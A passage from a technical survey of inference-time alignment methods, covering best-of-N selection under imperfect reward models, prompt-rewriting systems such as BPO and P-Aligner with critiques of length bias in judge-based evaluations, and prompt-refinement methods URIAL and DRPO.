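Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good any selection method can be when its scorer is imperfect. Their answer depends on coverage, which measures how readily the frozen model produces the answers that an ideal model would give. They define it as

C = average of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x), over answers y from the ideal model π*

where π₀ is the frozen model. If 5% of the frozen model's answers are good, and the ideal model gives only those answers in the same proportions, each good answer is 20 times as probable under the ideal model, so C = 20. A larger C therefore means worse coverage.

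The other quantity is the scorer's typical error, ε. It is the square root of the scorer's average squared error on the frozen model's ordinary answers. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the scorer's only mistake is to give a 1 to the one answer in 100 that deserves a 0, the average squared error is 0.01 and ε is 0.1.

Huang and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far best-of-N falls short of the ideal model. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

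shortfall ≤ C/N + √N · ε

The first term shrinks as N grows, because more drafts make it more likely that at least one is good. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as probable. If the scorer's worst mistakes are on rare, high-scoring answers, selection can raise the average squared error by a factor of N and the typical error by a factor of √N.

With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the formula's value falls from 0.47 for 50 drafts to 0.24 for 250, then rises to 0.71 for 5,000. Because the formula omits constants, only this pattern matters. N has to be large enough to find a good answer but small enough to avoid the scorer's worst mistakes, and sometimes no value does both well.

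Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N's shortfall can shrink more slowly than the scorer's error. In the hardest cases, making the error 1,000 times smaller makes the shortfall only about 100 times smaller. Huang and colleagues also proved that no selection method can always keep the shortfall below a quarter of √C · ε. Lowering this limit requires a more accurate scorer or a frozen model that gives good answers more often.

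### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' alternative limits how much more probable a high score can make an answer, however many drafts the software examines. It multiplies each answer's original probability by

max(0, (r − t)/b)

where r is the score, b sets how cautious the rule is, and the software chooses the threshold t so that the new probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below t get no probability, and above t, probability rises in a straight line with the score. This is the best possible distribution under a penalty on the chi-square divergence, which punishes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily than KL divergence does. The rule is pessimistic in that it treats a high score on an unusual answer as less trustworthy.

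Suppose one answer in 100 is flawed but scores 1, and the rest are split equally among scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. With b = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.31. The flawed answers become 3.45 times as likely, so the rule returns one about 3% of the time. It returns an answer scoring 0.9 73% of the time and one scoring 0.5 24% of the time. Best-of-100 would return a flawed answer 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always. The rule's drawback is that it sometimes returns a mediocre answer when a better one is available.

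The software first draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate t. It then considers answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. Here it would always accept a flawed answer, accept one scoring 0.9 about 86% of the time, and never accept one scoring 0.1.

Huang and colleagues proved that this rule matches the best achievable shortfall, apart from constant factors, and that its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. The proof assumes bounded rewards and independent drafts. The right value of b depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. Quality can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it won't fall below that level.

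They tested the rule with Phi-3-Mini, a small instruction-tuned model, and four reward models, using up to 8,192 drafts per question. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to a single answer:

| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
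| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-N gave worse answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) than no selection did, and the pessimistic rule prevented this loss. With the two largest scorers, best-of-N did slightly better on the same problems. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best value of b for each case but kept N fixed at 8,192. A smaller N might have removed much of the difference.

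Huang and colleagues suggest another reason for the small differences. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. The pessimistic rule should have a greater advantage when quality varies by degrees, as it does for most human preferences, but these three tests could not show this.

### Choosing N by calibration

A simpler remedy is to keep best-of-N but stop increasing N before quality falls. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, needs a sample of answers with two ratings each, one from the ordinary scorer and one from a more trusted source, such as a stronger but slower judge. It ranks the answers by the ordinary score and records the trusted rating at each rank.

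The effect of best-of-N on an answer's probability depends only on N and the answer's rank, so HedgeTune can estimate the average trusted rating for any N from the same sample. It then looks for the N at which that average stops rising. For the scorer in the first example, which is fooled by 1% of answers, it would choose nine or ten drafts.

The same procedure can tune soft best-of-N by keeping N fixed and adjusting the temperature, which controls how strongly the random choice favours high scores. If higher scores don't indicate better drafts, the best setting gives every draft an equal chance of being chosen.

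Khalaf and colleagues first tested this in an artificial setting. They had a small Pythia model write 60,000 answers to one prompt, then constructed scores that were correct except among the top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With about 50 or more drafts, the answers selected by soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature had about 10% more true reward than those selected by ordinary best-of-N.

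A more realistic test used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the trusted source. The scorers had only 44 million parameters and were trained on AlpacaRM's preferences, in some cases after a quarter of the labels had been corrupted. Over-optimisation appeared in several of these runs, and tuning either N or the temperature avoided the decline. But current reward models are many times larger, so the test is weak evidence of how often they need such tuning.

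HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as N, the number of drafts, grows. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which can't be right. Suppose that quality rises with the scorer's ranking up to the 90th percentile, answers from there to the 99.9th percentile are worthless, and answers above the 99.9th are perfect. Average quality is then 0.41 for one draft, 0.45 for five, 0.05 for 50 and 0.99 for 5,000, so it turns twice. Real scorers may rarely behave like this, but estimating quality across the whole range of N is safer than stopping at the first peak.

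Calibration also finds a single N for a whole set of prompts. If the scorer is reliable on requests for recipes but unreliable on legal questions, that N may be too low for the recipes and too high for the legal questions. Huang and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to know where quality starts to fall for a particular prompt. The pessimistic rule partly avoids this problem because it computes a new threshold for every prompt, although b stays the same.

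### Using several scorers

Combining scorers can help if they make different mistakes. The software might average their scores or use the lowest one. Suppose two scorers each overrate 1% of answers. If their errors are independent, both overrate the same answer only once in 10,000 drafts. The chance that at least one of 100 drafts is overrated is 63% with a single scorer, but 1% when the software uses the lower of two scores.

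A second scorer doesn't help if it overrates the same flawed responses as the first. This is a realistic concern because developers often train reward models on similar data and from similar base models. Gao and colleagues mention the substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human judges. Khalaf and colleagues write that earlier attempts to use several scorers, or to penalise moving away from the original model, had "varying success" and required extra computation.

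Using several scorers has a practical advantage over calibration because it needs no trusted ratings. The developer still has to check that the scorers give bad answers different scores, since similar scores may only reflect a shared mistake.

### Sampling instead of taking the maximum

Best-of-N has no fixed target, because it concentrates on ever higher scores as N grows. QAlign, the method Faria and Smith (2025) present in *Sample, Don't Search*, instead uses extra computation to get closer to a fixed distribution. It aims for the ideal aligned model from the RLHF objective, whose formula contains the factor exp(r/β). Here β is again the strength of the KL penalty, not Gao and colleagues' constant.

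QAlign begins with an ordinary answer and repeatedly revises it. The software picks a random position, keeps the text before it, and has the frozen model write a new ending. It then accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · length_old/length_new)

If β = 0.5 and a new version of the same length scores half a point less than the old one, the software accepts it 37% of the time. It always accepts a higher-scoring version of the same length. The length ratio corrects for longer answers having more positions where a revision can start. If the software rejects the new version, it keeps the old one and tries again.

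Over many rounds, the answers come to follow the target distribution. Because the process occasionally accepts a lower score, it doesn't simply climb to the highest score it can find. QAlign then chooses one of the answers by majority vote or, for open-ended text, by minimum Bayes risk decoding. It only needs a model that can continue a given text, without access to token probabilities.

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on Tülu 3 8B, using a version trained on example answers but not on preferences. The reward model came from the same project. With 1,024 samples per question, average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following was as follows:

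| Method | Uses the scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | yes | 53.5% |
| Majority vote | no | 62.3% |
| Vote weighted by score | yes | 59.2% |
| QAlign | yes | 67.1% |

QAlign's lead of 13.6 points over best-of-N overstates the benefit of sampling from the target distribution. A plain vote, which doesn't use the scorer, beat best-of-N by 8.8 points, leaving 4.8 points for everything else QAlign does. The weighted vote gives each independent draft a weight of exp(r/β), so in theory it approaches the same target as QAlign, but it did worse than the plain vote because it scored very low on instruction-following. QAlign's advantage therefore seems to come partly from revising answers towards higher-scoring text, and not only from choosing a safer target.

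In another experiment, Faria and Smith trained a reward model specifically for school mathematics and used it with Llama 3.1 8B. Best-of-N was more accurate than QAlign with fewer drafts, but its accuracy eventually fell as the number of drafts grew, while QAlign's kept improving. On a variant of the test with changed numbers and irrelevant details, where the reward model was less reliable, QAlign only matched the plain vote. A developer who has a good scorer but can generate only a few drafts may therefore do better with best-of-N.

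A fixed target also offers limited protection, because the scorer still defines it. Suppose that β = 0.5 and that one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that raises its score five points above all the others. The target multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, so flawed answers make up about 69% of its output. More computation would only bring QAlign's share of flawed answers closer to that figure. Huang and colleagues' rule would be less vulnerable because its multiplier grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially. They cite a proof that the KL-based target can fail to achieve their guarantee, whatever the value of β.

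Calibrating N or the temperature is the sensible first remedy for a developer who can get trusted ratings for a sample of answers. It changes little about the method, and the developer can also use the ratings to check whether the scorer is any use. The pessimistic rule and QAlign are more attractive when the developer wants to use a lot of computation per prompt, but each also has a setting that needs tuning.

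### Have better reward models moved the peak?

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. The study repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as scorers. Each scorer learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The study then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 drafts per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward for each scorer.

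This peak reward rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. This held for all three scorer sizes, and also when random noise had reversed about a third of the preference labels. For the smallest scorer, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root.

Aouad and colleagues also derived a ceiling on the improvement, under the assumption that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

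improvement ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 24%. Raising K above about log(pM) brings no further benefit in theory and risks over-optimisation in practice.

This suggests that more drafts can be useful when the scorer is better trained. The KL divergence of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, so with 100 times as many comparisons, the useful number of drafts could grow by up to 100 times. The improvement that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee depends on the square root of M, which would allow only a tenfold increase. Their experiments support the predicted height of the peak but do not confirm where it occurs.

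Other results support this. In Huang and colleagues' tests, only the smallest scorer made the model less accurate on GSM8K than a single answer, even with 8,192 drafts. Lin and Zhang measured a gain in helpfulness for best-of-64 with Skywork-Reward-V2, a much newer reward model, but a result at one value of N can't show whether quality had already peaked. In all of these experiments, a model or an answer key supplied the true reward, so they don't show how many drafts a current reward model can choose from before people start to like the answers less.

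## How can rewriting a user's prompt improve the answer?

Unlike selection, rewriting the prompt changes which answers the frozen model tends to give. The tenant who asks about a deposit may get two sentences or two pages, because a short request doesn't specify which would help. If people usually prefer answers that list the steps in order, software can add a request for ordered steps to the prompt, and the model will often provide them.

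### How BPO learns to rewrite

Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) learns from about 14,000 prompts in four public datasets, where each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. People chose most of the preferred answers, but GPT-4 chose them in one dataset, which supplies about a third of the examples.

Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the two answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness before it rewrote each prompt. Suppose one answer recommends that the tenant send a dated letter and keep copies, while the other only recommends a lawyer. ChatGPT might then add a request for concrete steps to the prompt, because the better answer gives them. They instructed it to keep the user's meaning and all the original information, and to avoid adding detailed demands that the user had not made.

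The 7-billion-parameter rewriter then learned to produce the new prompt from the old one. Training minimised

−(1/N) · Σₜ log P(token t of new prompt | old prompt, earlier tokens of new prompt)

where N is the length of the new prompt. The loss is low when the rewriter gives a high probability to each token that ChatGPT wrote. The rewriter never sees the two answers, so it has to learn which additions usually lead to better ones. Once trained, it needs only the user's prompt.

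Cheng and colleagues examined 500 rewritten prompts and found four common kinds of change, which can occur together:

| Kind of change | Original request | What the new prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evaluate (6+2)*(2-2) | The result, with each step explained |
| Clarification | Find an idiom for "the situation" of a hard-working team | An idiom for hard work that leads to success |
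| Enrichment | Tell me about Harry Potter | A detailed overview of the origins, main characters, magical world and themes |
| Safety | How to hot-wire a car | Security measures that protect a car |

The safety example replaces the request with a different one, whereas the other three add to what the user asked.

### Gains over the original prompt

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to rewritten prompts with the same model's answers to the originals, using 732 prompts from four test sets. Answers to the rewritten prompts won more often than they lost. Averaged over the four sets, the margin was 22.0 percentage points for gpt-3.5-turbo, 10.1 for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. With an early version of Claude as the judge, the margins were 19.3, 9.2 and 7.1.

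With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4 won about 43% of comparisons and lost 33%, a margin of 10.1 points. Most of that margin came from one test set, Dolly Eval, where it was 28 points. On the other three, it was between 2 and 6 points.

The preference data made a large difference. When gpt-3.5-turbo rewrote the prompts without having learned from any comparisons, its margin over the original prompts was only 4.6 points, and on one test set it lost by 19. Asking a model to improve a prompt is therefore not enough to make the answers reliably better. (Cheng and colleagues also tested BPO against PPO and DPO, and in combination with them, as discussed below.)

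Llama 2 chat 13B with rewritten prompts beat the 70B version with original prompts by 11.9 points. With rewritten prompts, the 70B model beat that same baseline by 16.8 points, which is not much more. Since rewriting let the 13B model do nearly as well as one five times its size, the judge may have been responding more to how full the answers were than to the model's ability.

### How much of the gain is length?

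Rewritten prompts often ask for details, examples and explanations, so they tend to produce longer answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that language models acting as judges tend to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) calls a measure "length gameable" if telling a model to be more or less verbose significantly changes the model's score. A prompt rewriter can unintentionally change the score in the same way.

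AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the length-controlled version uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. For example, if a model wins 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of that log-odds to length, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Length control also raises the correlation between the test's ranking of models and the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

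Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *P3*, tested BPO this way on five models, including two versions of GPT-4. They also tested PAS, a system from Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PAS*, which adds a short note to the user's prompt instead of rewriting it. The average scores were:

| Test | Original prompt | BPO | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 47.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 39.6 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
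| Arena-Hard | 51.9 | 51.3 | 56.1 |

Controlling for answer length removed more than half of BPO's gain on AlpacaEval and about 70% of PAS's. For the April 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo, BPO's gain fell from 8.5 points to 0.3, while for Llama 3 70B it fell only from 5.7 to 4.8. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts, BPO did not improve the average score.

These gains are not directly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' margins, because AlpacaEval compares every model with the same reference answers rather than its own earlier answers. The correction for length is also imperfect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* adds that the regression needs both longer and shorter answers from each model.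 A rewriter that lengthens nearly every answer may provide too few shorter ones.

Controlling for length can also remove a real benefit from the score, since a user with a legal problem may need the longer answer. But BPO's original tests did not separate this benefit from the judge's preference for longer answers, so the 22-point margin for gpt-3.5-turbo probably overstates how much better the answers were.

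### Can a rewriter match fine-tuning?

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, approach this question mathematically. They consider a prompter, a trainable model that turns the user's prompt x into a new prompt x′, in front of a frozen model. The prompter's goal is a high average reward, with a penalty of strength λ on its KL divergence from an initial prompter ρ₀. The best prompter under this goal is

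ρ*(x′|x) = ρ₀(x′|x) · exp(R(x,x′)/λ) / Z(x)

R(x,x′) is the average reward of the frozen model's answers to the new prompt, when those answers are scored against the original prompt. The formula has the same form as the one for the ideal aligned model in RLHF, but it reweights prompts instead of answers.

Their main theorem limits how far this arrangement can fall short of the ideal RLHF model in average reward:

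shortfall ≤ r_max · A + r_max · B − λ · KL(ρ*, ρ₀)

Here r_max is the highest possible reward. A is the average distance between the RLHF model's answers and the frozen model's answers to the original prompt. B is the average distance between the frozen model's answers to the original prompt and its answers to the initial prompter's rewrites. Both use total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never give the same answer.

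Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the frozen model averages 0.4 on the original prompt, and A is 0.6. With no prompter, the shortfall is at most 0.6. Now suppose an initial prompter finds a perfect rewrite once in 100 attempts and otherwise leaves the prompt unchanged. With λ = 0.1, the best prompter uses the perfect rewrite about 80% of the time. B is at most 0.01 and the KL term is 0.32, so the limit falls to 0.6 + 0.01 − 0.32 = 0.29.

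The theorem is much less informative when the initial prompter changes prompts often. Suppose half of its versions raise the average reward to 0.8, and the answers to these are at a distance of 0.5 from the originals. B is then 0.25 and the KL term only 0.06, so the limit is 0.79, which is worse than with no prompter. The real shortfall is at most 0.21, because the best prompter would give an average reward of 0.79 and no model's reward can exceed 1.

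The theorem therefore does not show that rewriting can match fine-tuning. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that rewriting could if the prompter moved far enough from its starting point, but λ and the rewards determine this distance, so a developer can't choose it freely. The KL term in the limit also shrinks towards zero when λ is very large or very small. The theorem assumes that the prompter is exactly optimal and that the reward measures true quality, so it doesn't account for over-optimisation.

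Their experiments are more encouraging. They used PPO to train two small prompters, Phi-3.5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Each rewrote prompts for two frozen models. The results table lists these as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but the text names Llama for both. The prompts came from the UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Orca datasets.

GPT-4 compared answers to the rewritten prompts with answers to the original prompts, using 100 samples for each combination. The prompter won 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied the other, averaging 58% wins and 29% losses. It also raised the average reward model score above the frozen model's and close to that of a version fine-tuned with RLHF. Trivedi and colleagues call these experiments a proof of concept. The experiments did not control for length or compare Align-Pro with other rewriters.

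### Rewriting by stated principles

BPO never defines what makes a prompt better. *P-Aligner* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limits BPO's gains, and replaces ChatGPT's free rewriting with ten written principles. These include clarifying the request, adding background, improving the tone, asking for facts instead of speculation, and telling the model to decline offensive requests politely. Some of the principles apply only to coding or mathematics.

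To build the training data, the software searches a tree of prompts, much as RAIN searches a tree of answers. At each step, GPT-4 rewrites an existing version by applying one principle. Llama 3.1 8B then writes three answers to the new version, and the average of their reward model scores becomes the prompt's score. The reward model scores the answers against the user's original prompt, so a version that changes the question should score badly.

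The value of a prompt version is the average of its own score and the values of the versions derived from it. If a prompt scores 0.10 and its two rewrites have values of 0.14 and 0.12, the prompt's value is 0.12. The search weighs these values against visit counts, as RAIN does. Song, Gao and colleagues ran the search from 10,000 starting prompts, then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter rewriter on pairs of the best and worst versions of each prompt.

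They compared each model's answers with GPT-4o's on the four test sets from the BPO experiments. The average win rates were:

| Answering model | Original prompt | BPO | P-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-SimPO | 62% | 67% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 23% |

The increase from 7% to 58% for GPT-4-turbo probably overstates how much the answers improved. Rewriting a prompt does not make a model more capable, so the judge was probably responding largely to length, tone or layout, which the experiment did not control for. One published example supports this. When asked who was the lead singer of Aerosmith, Gemma answered "Steven Tyler" in a single sentence. BPO left the question unchanged, but P-Aligner turned it into a polite request for information about the singer, and the answer gained a paragraph on his raspy voice and stage presence.

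Gains were smaller on ArenaHard, whose prompts are already more specific. GPT-4-turbo's headline average gain over BPO is 28 points, but the average across the four test sets in the table is 35. If the headline figure also includes ArenaHard, the gain on that test set was only about one point.

Applying several principles in succession seems to have mattered more than finding the best version of the prompt. When the training data came from two-step searches, GPT-4-turbo's win rate was 23%, about the same as with BPO. Choosing versions at random from the full searches still gave 49%.

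### Rewriters in 2026

Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026), in *TAPR*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite prompts. Half of its reward came from the quality of the final answer, and half from a score of 0 to 5 based on whether the rewritten prompt kept the original meaning and followed common advice on writing prompts.

In the main tests, Phi-4-mini rewrote the general instruction for a task, such as "Answer the question." Llama 3.1 8B answered 56.3% of trivia questions correctly with this original instruction, 48.8% with a rewrite Phi-4-mini produced before it was trained as a rewriter, and 59.2% with one it produced after training. Accuracy does not reward extra detail as a preference judge might, so this gain suggests that rewriting can do more than lengthen answers. But Savolainen and colleagues ran each training and evaluation only once, so the gain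 of 2.9 points over the original instruction is uncertain.

Rewriting can also harm a prompt that was already good. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) studied search queries, for which the "answer" is a ranked list of documents. Rewriting raised a standard measure of ranking quality by 5.1% for poorly worded queries but lowered it by 9.0% for well-worded ones, mostly because it replaced useful terms. Software that tried to predict which queries to rewrite did not reliably do better than rewriting none.

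Chat models usually recognise synonyms more easily than search systems do, so the harm may be smaller in conversation. Current models may also need less help with vague prompts than the older models used in most of these experiments. Neither 2026 study settles this, because TAPR's main tests used a model released in 2024 and the other study did not test chat.

### When the rewrite changes what the user meant

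The main objection to rewriting is that it may replace what a user wanted with what annotators typically liked. Suppose the tenant is on good terms with the landlord and wants to send a friendly reminder. The tenant's own prompt could be read as a request for either a reminder or help with a dispute, but a rewriter that has learned to ask for lawful steps and evidence may lead the model to write a correct guide to a dispute the tenant hoped to avoid.

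Cheng and colleagues reported several errors of this kind. BPO turned a request to open a discussion about "a given topic" into one about the future of artificial intelligence. It also changed a request for a short essay on the Second World War into one for a detailed essay. Cheng and colleagues traced this error to training examples in which annotators had preferred answers that ignored the user's constraints. When a user supplied a text about dolphins and asked for five facts from it, BPO dropped the text. The rewriter also tends to alter passages that a user only wants summarised.

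A judge model may not detect such changes even if it is given the original prompt, because it has no more information about the user's unstated wishes than the rewriter does, and it may share the annotators' preference for detail. High win rates are therefore weak evidence against the objection.

The simplest safeguard is to show the user the rewritten prompt. Cheng and colleagues count it as an advantage of BPO that anyone can read the original and rewritten prompts side by side, which isn't possible with a change to a model's weights. But this only protects users who see the new prompt and can reject it, and someone with a quick question may not want to check a paragraph written on their behalf.

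Developers can instead have software check that the meaning stays the same. TAPR's reward for the prompt checks this during training, and P-Aligner's scoring against the original prompt checks it indirectly. Neither check is strict, because in TAPR a better answer can make up for a lower prompt score, and P-Aligner's reward model may score a long answer to a short question above a brief one. Instructing ChatGPT to preserve the user's meaning did not prevent BPO's errors either.

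PAS is more cautious. It leaves the user's words intact and adds a note of about 30 words at most. Zheng and colleagues told the model that wrote their training notes to help explain the prompt without extending it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PAS scored higher on average than BPO even after controlling for length, so keeping the original wording need not make the answers worse. The note can still push the answer in the wrong direction, but the answering model at least receives the user's original wording.

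Asking the user is safer than guessing when a request has several plausible meanings. The software could have asked which topic the user wanted to discuss, or whether the tenant wanted a reminder or legal advice. BPO, PAS, P-Aligner and TAPR all guess. Their tests also don't reward asking, because each test scores a single reply to a single prompt, and a clarifying question would probably lose to almost any full answer.

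## How do repeated rounds of refinement work?

Repeated refinement uses the model's answers to decide what to change next. A prompt rewriter such as BPO changes the prompt before the model has answered, so it can't correct a rewrite that turns out badly. A developer can refine the system prompt and examples that go in front of every user's question over many rounds, then leave them fixed. Alternatively, software can improve a single answer over a few rounds while the user waits.

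For the tenant, the first loop might add a line to the system prompt telling the model to point out when an answer depends on local law. The second might have the model add a deadline for the landlord to reply, if this draft lacks one. The first loop runs only once but produces the same text for everybody, while the second can fix faults in a single answer but has to run again for every question.

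### URIAL: standing instructions written by hand

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt written without repeated refinement that later methods use as a baseline. URIAL puts 1,011 tokens before the user's question to a base model. The prompt begins with a system prompt, adapted from the one for Llama 2 chat, that describes a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant. Three example questions with answers follow, about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money.

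The example answers deliberately open with a friendly restatement of the question, continue with a numbered list where one fits, and end with a short summary. The answer about the friend comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to respond, instead of only refusing.

Lin and colleagues chose this emphasis after analysing which tokens alignment training changes. They had Llama 2 7B chat answer 1,000 questions, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the model's base version the same question and answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and among the top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while words that carried facts seldom changed. The two models also differed less as the answer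 went on.

This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. The base model always continued from text that the chat model had written, so it never had to produce the right opening itself. In an answer of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that turns compliance into a refusal. The analysis does explain why a few examples might be enough, since a base model that starts in the right style may need little more help.

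To test this, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on five aspects such as helpfulness and depth, and had ChatGPT rate the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. The results for the Llama 2 7B base model were:

| Text before the question | Average score | Safety | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 2.90 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Plain examples | 3.18 | 1.97 | 87 |
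| Examples retrieved for each question | 3.72 | 2.17 | 157 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 | 200 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 | 179 |

URIAL's fixed examples did better than examples chosen from a collection of 800,000 to match each question. But URIAL adds a system prompt as well as restyling the answers, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The eight-example version was safer but scored lower on every other aspect. With Mistral 7B, a different set of three examples in the same style scored 4.64 against 4.63 for the original set, so the particular questions seem to matter little. (Lin and colleagues also compared URIAL with fine-tuned models, as discussed below.)

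### DRPO: searching for better instructions

Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, replaced the human prompt writer with an automated search. Their method, DRPO, uses GPT-4 Turbo both to evaluate the frozen model's answers and to rewrite its instructions. In reinforcement learning terms, a state is the current text, either a system prompt or the answer part of an example. An action is written feedback on that text, which GPT-4 uses to rewrite the text, producing the next state.

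The word "dynamic" in the name refers to how DRPO scores answers. A poem and a medical question need different virtues, so GPT-4 first picks between two and five criteria that suit the query. It can choose from a list of 14, which includes factuality, conciseness, empathy and acknowledging the system's limitations, or propose new ones. It then scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion, with a short reason. The reward is the average:

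R = (1/n) · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where n is the number of chosen criteria. For the tenant's question, GPT-4 might choose helpfulness, factuality and limitations. If an answer scores 4, 3 and 2, its reward is 3. The reason for the lowest score might be that the answer treats one country's law as universal, and GPT-4 could then add an instruction about local law to the system prompt.

DRPO improves the examples first. Singla and colleagues started with 16 questions and answers, half about harmful requests and half about ordinary information. Three came from URIAL, and GPT-4 wrote the others. GPT-4 then revised each answer five times. The paper presents this stage as a search too, but its settings allow only one version at a time, so in the published pseudocode each revision replaces the last even if it scores lower. The scores can therefore affect the examples only through the accompanying feedback.

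Next, the software searches for a better system prompt, starting from a basic one such as "You are a helpful assistant." In each of 20 rounds, the software takes one sample question, retrieves the two improved examples most similar to it, and has the frozen model answer with the current system prompt. GPT-4 evaluates the answer and proposes three new versions of the prompt. The software does this for the two best prompts found so far and keeps the best two of the results, a procedure called beam search. It examines about 120 prompts in all.

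Since each round uses a single question, a prompt can be kept just because it happens to suit that question. GPT-4 is instructed to write a prompt that suits all kinds of queries, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The finished system prompt is specific to one frozen model, though the same 16 examples can be used with every model.

### What DRPO achieved

Singla and colleagues used the same 800 ordinary questions as Lin and colleagues, with a newer and stricter version of GPT-4 as the judge. They left out safety because every method scored close to the maximum. Their results cover eight models, though for GPT-4 they give only a score with the basic prompt:

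| Model | Basic prompt | URIAL | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 4.07 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.55 |
| GPT-4 | 4.24 | – | – |

DRPO had the highest average score for all seven models it was tested on. According to the paper's abstract, base models with DRPO also outperform their fine-tuned counterparts. This is true of Mistral and Llama 2 when the fine-tuned version has only a basic prompt, but not of Llama 3, where the base model scored 3.88 and the fine-tuned one 4.07. The URIAL scores for the Llama 3 base model are identical on all five aspects to those of the fine-tuned Mistral model, so one row is probably a copying error.

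DRPO's gains over URIAL were disproportionately in depth. For the fine-tuned Llama 3 model, depth rose by 0.53 points, while helpfulness rose by 0.06, clarity stayed the same and factuality fell slightly. Depth is both one of DRPO's 14 criteria and one of the test's five aspects, and versions of GPT-4 Turbo served as optimiser, evaluator and final judge. The instructions may therefore have been tuned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates as thorough. Human raters or a length-controlled comparison could have tested this, but Singla and colleagues report neither for DRPO.

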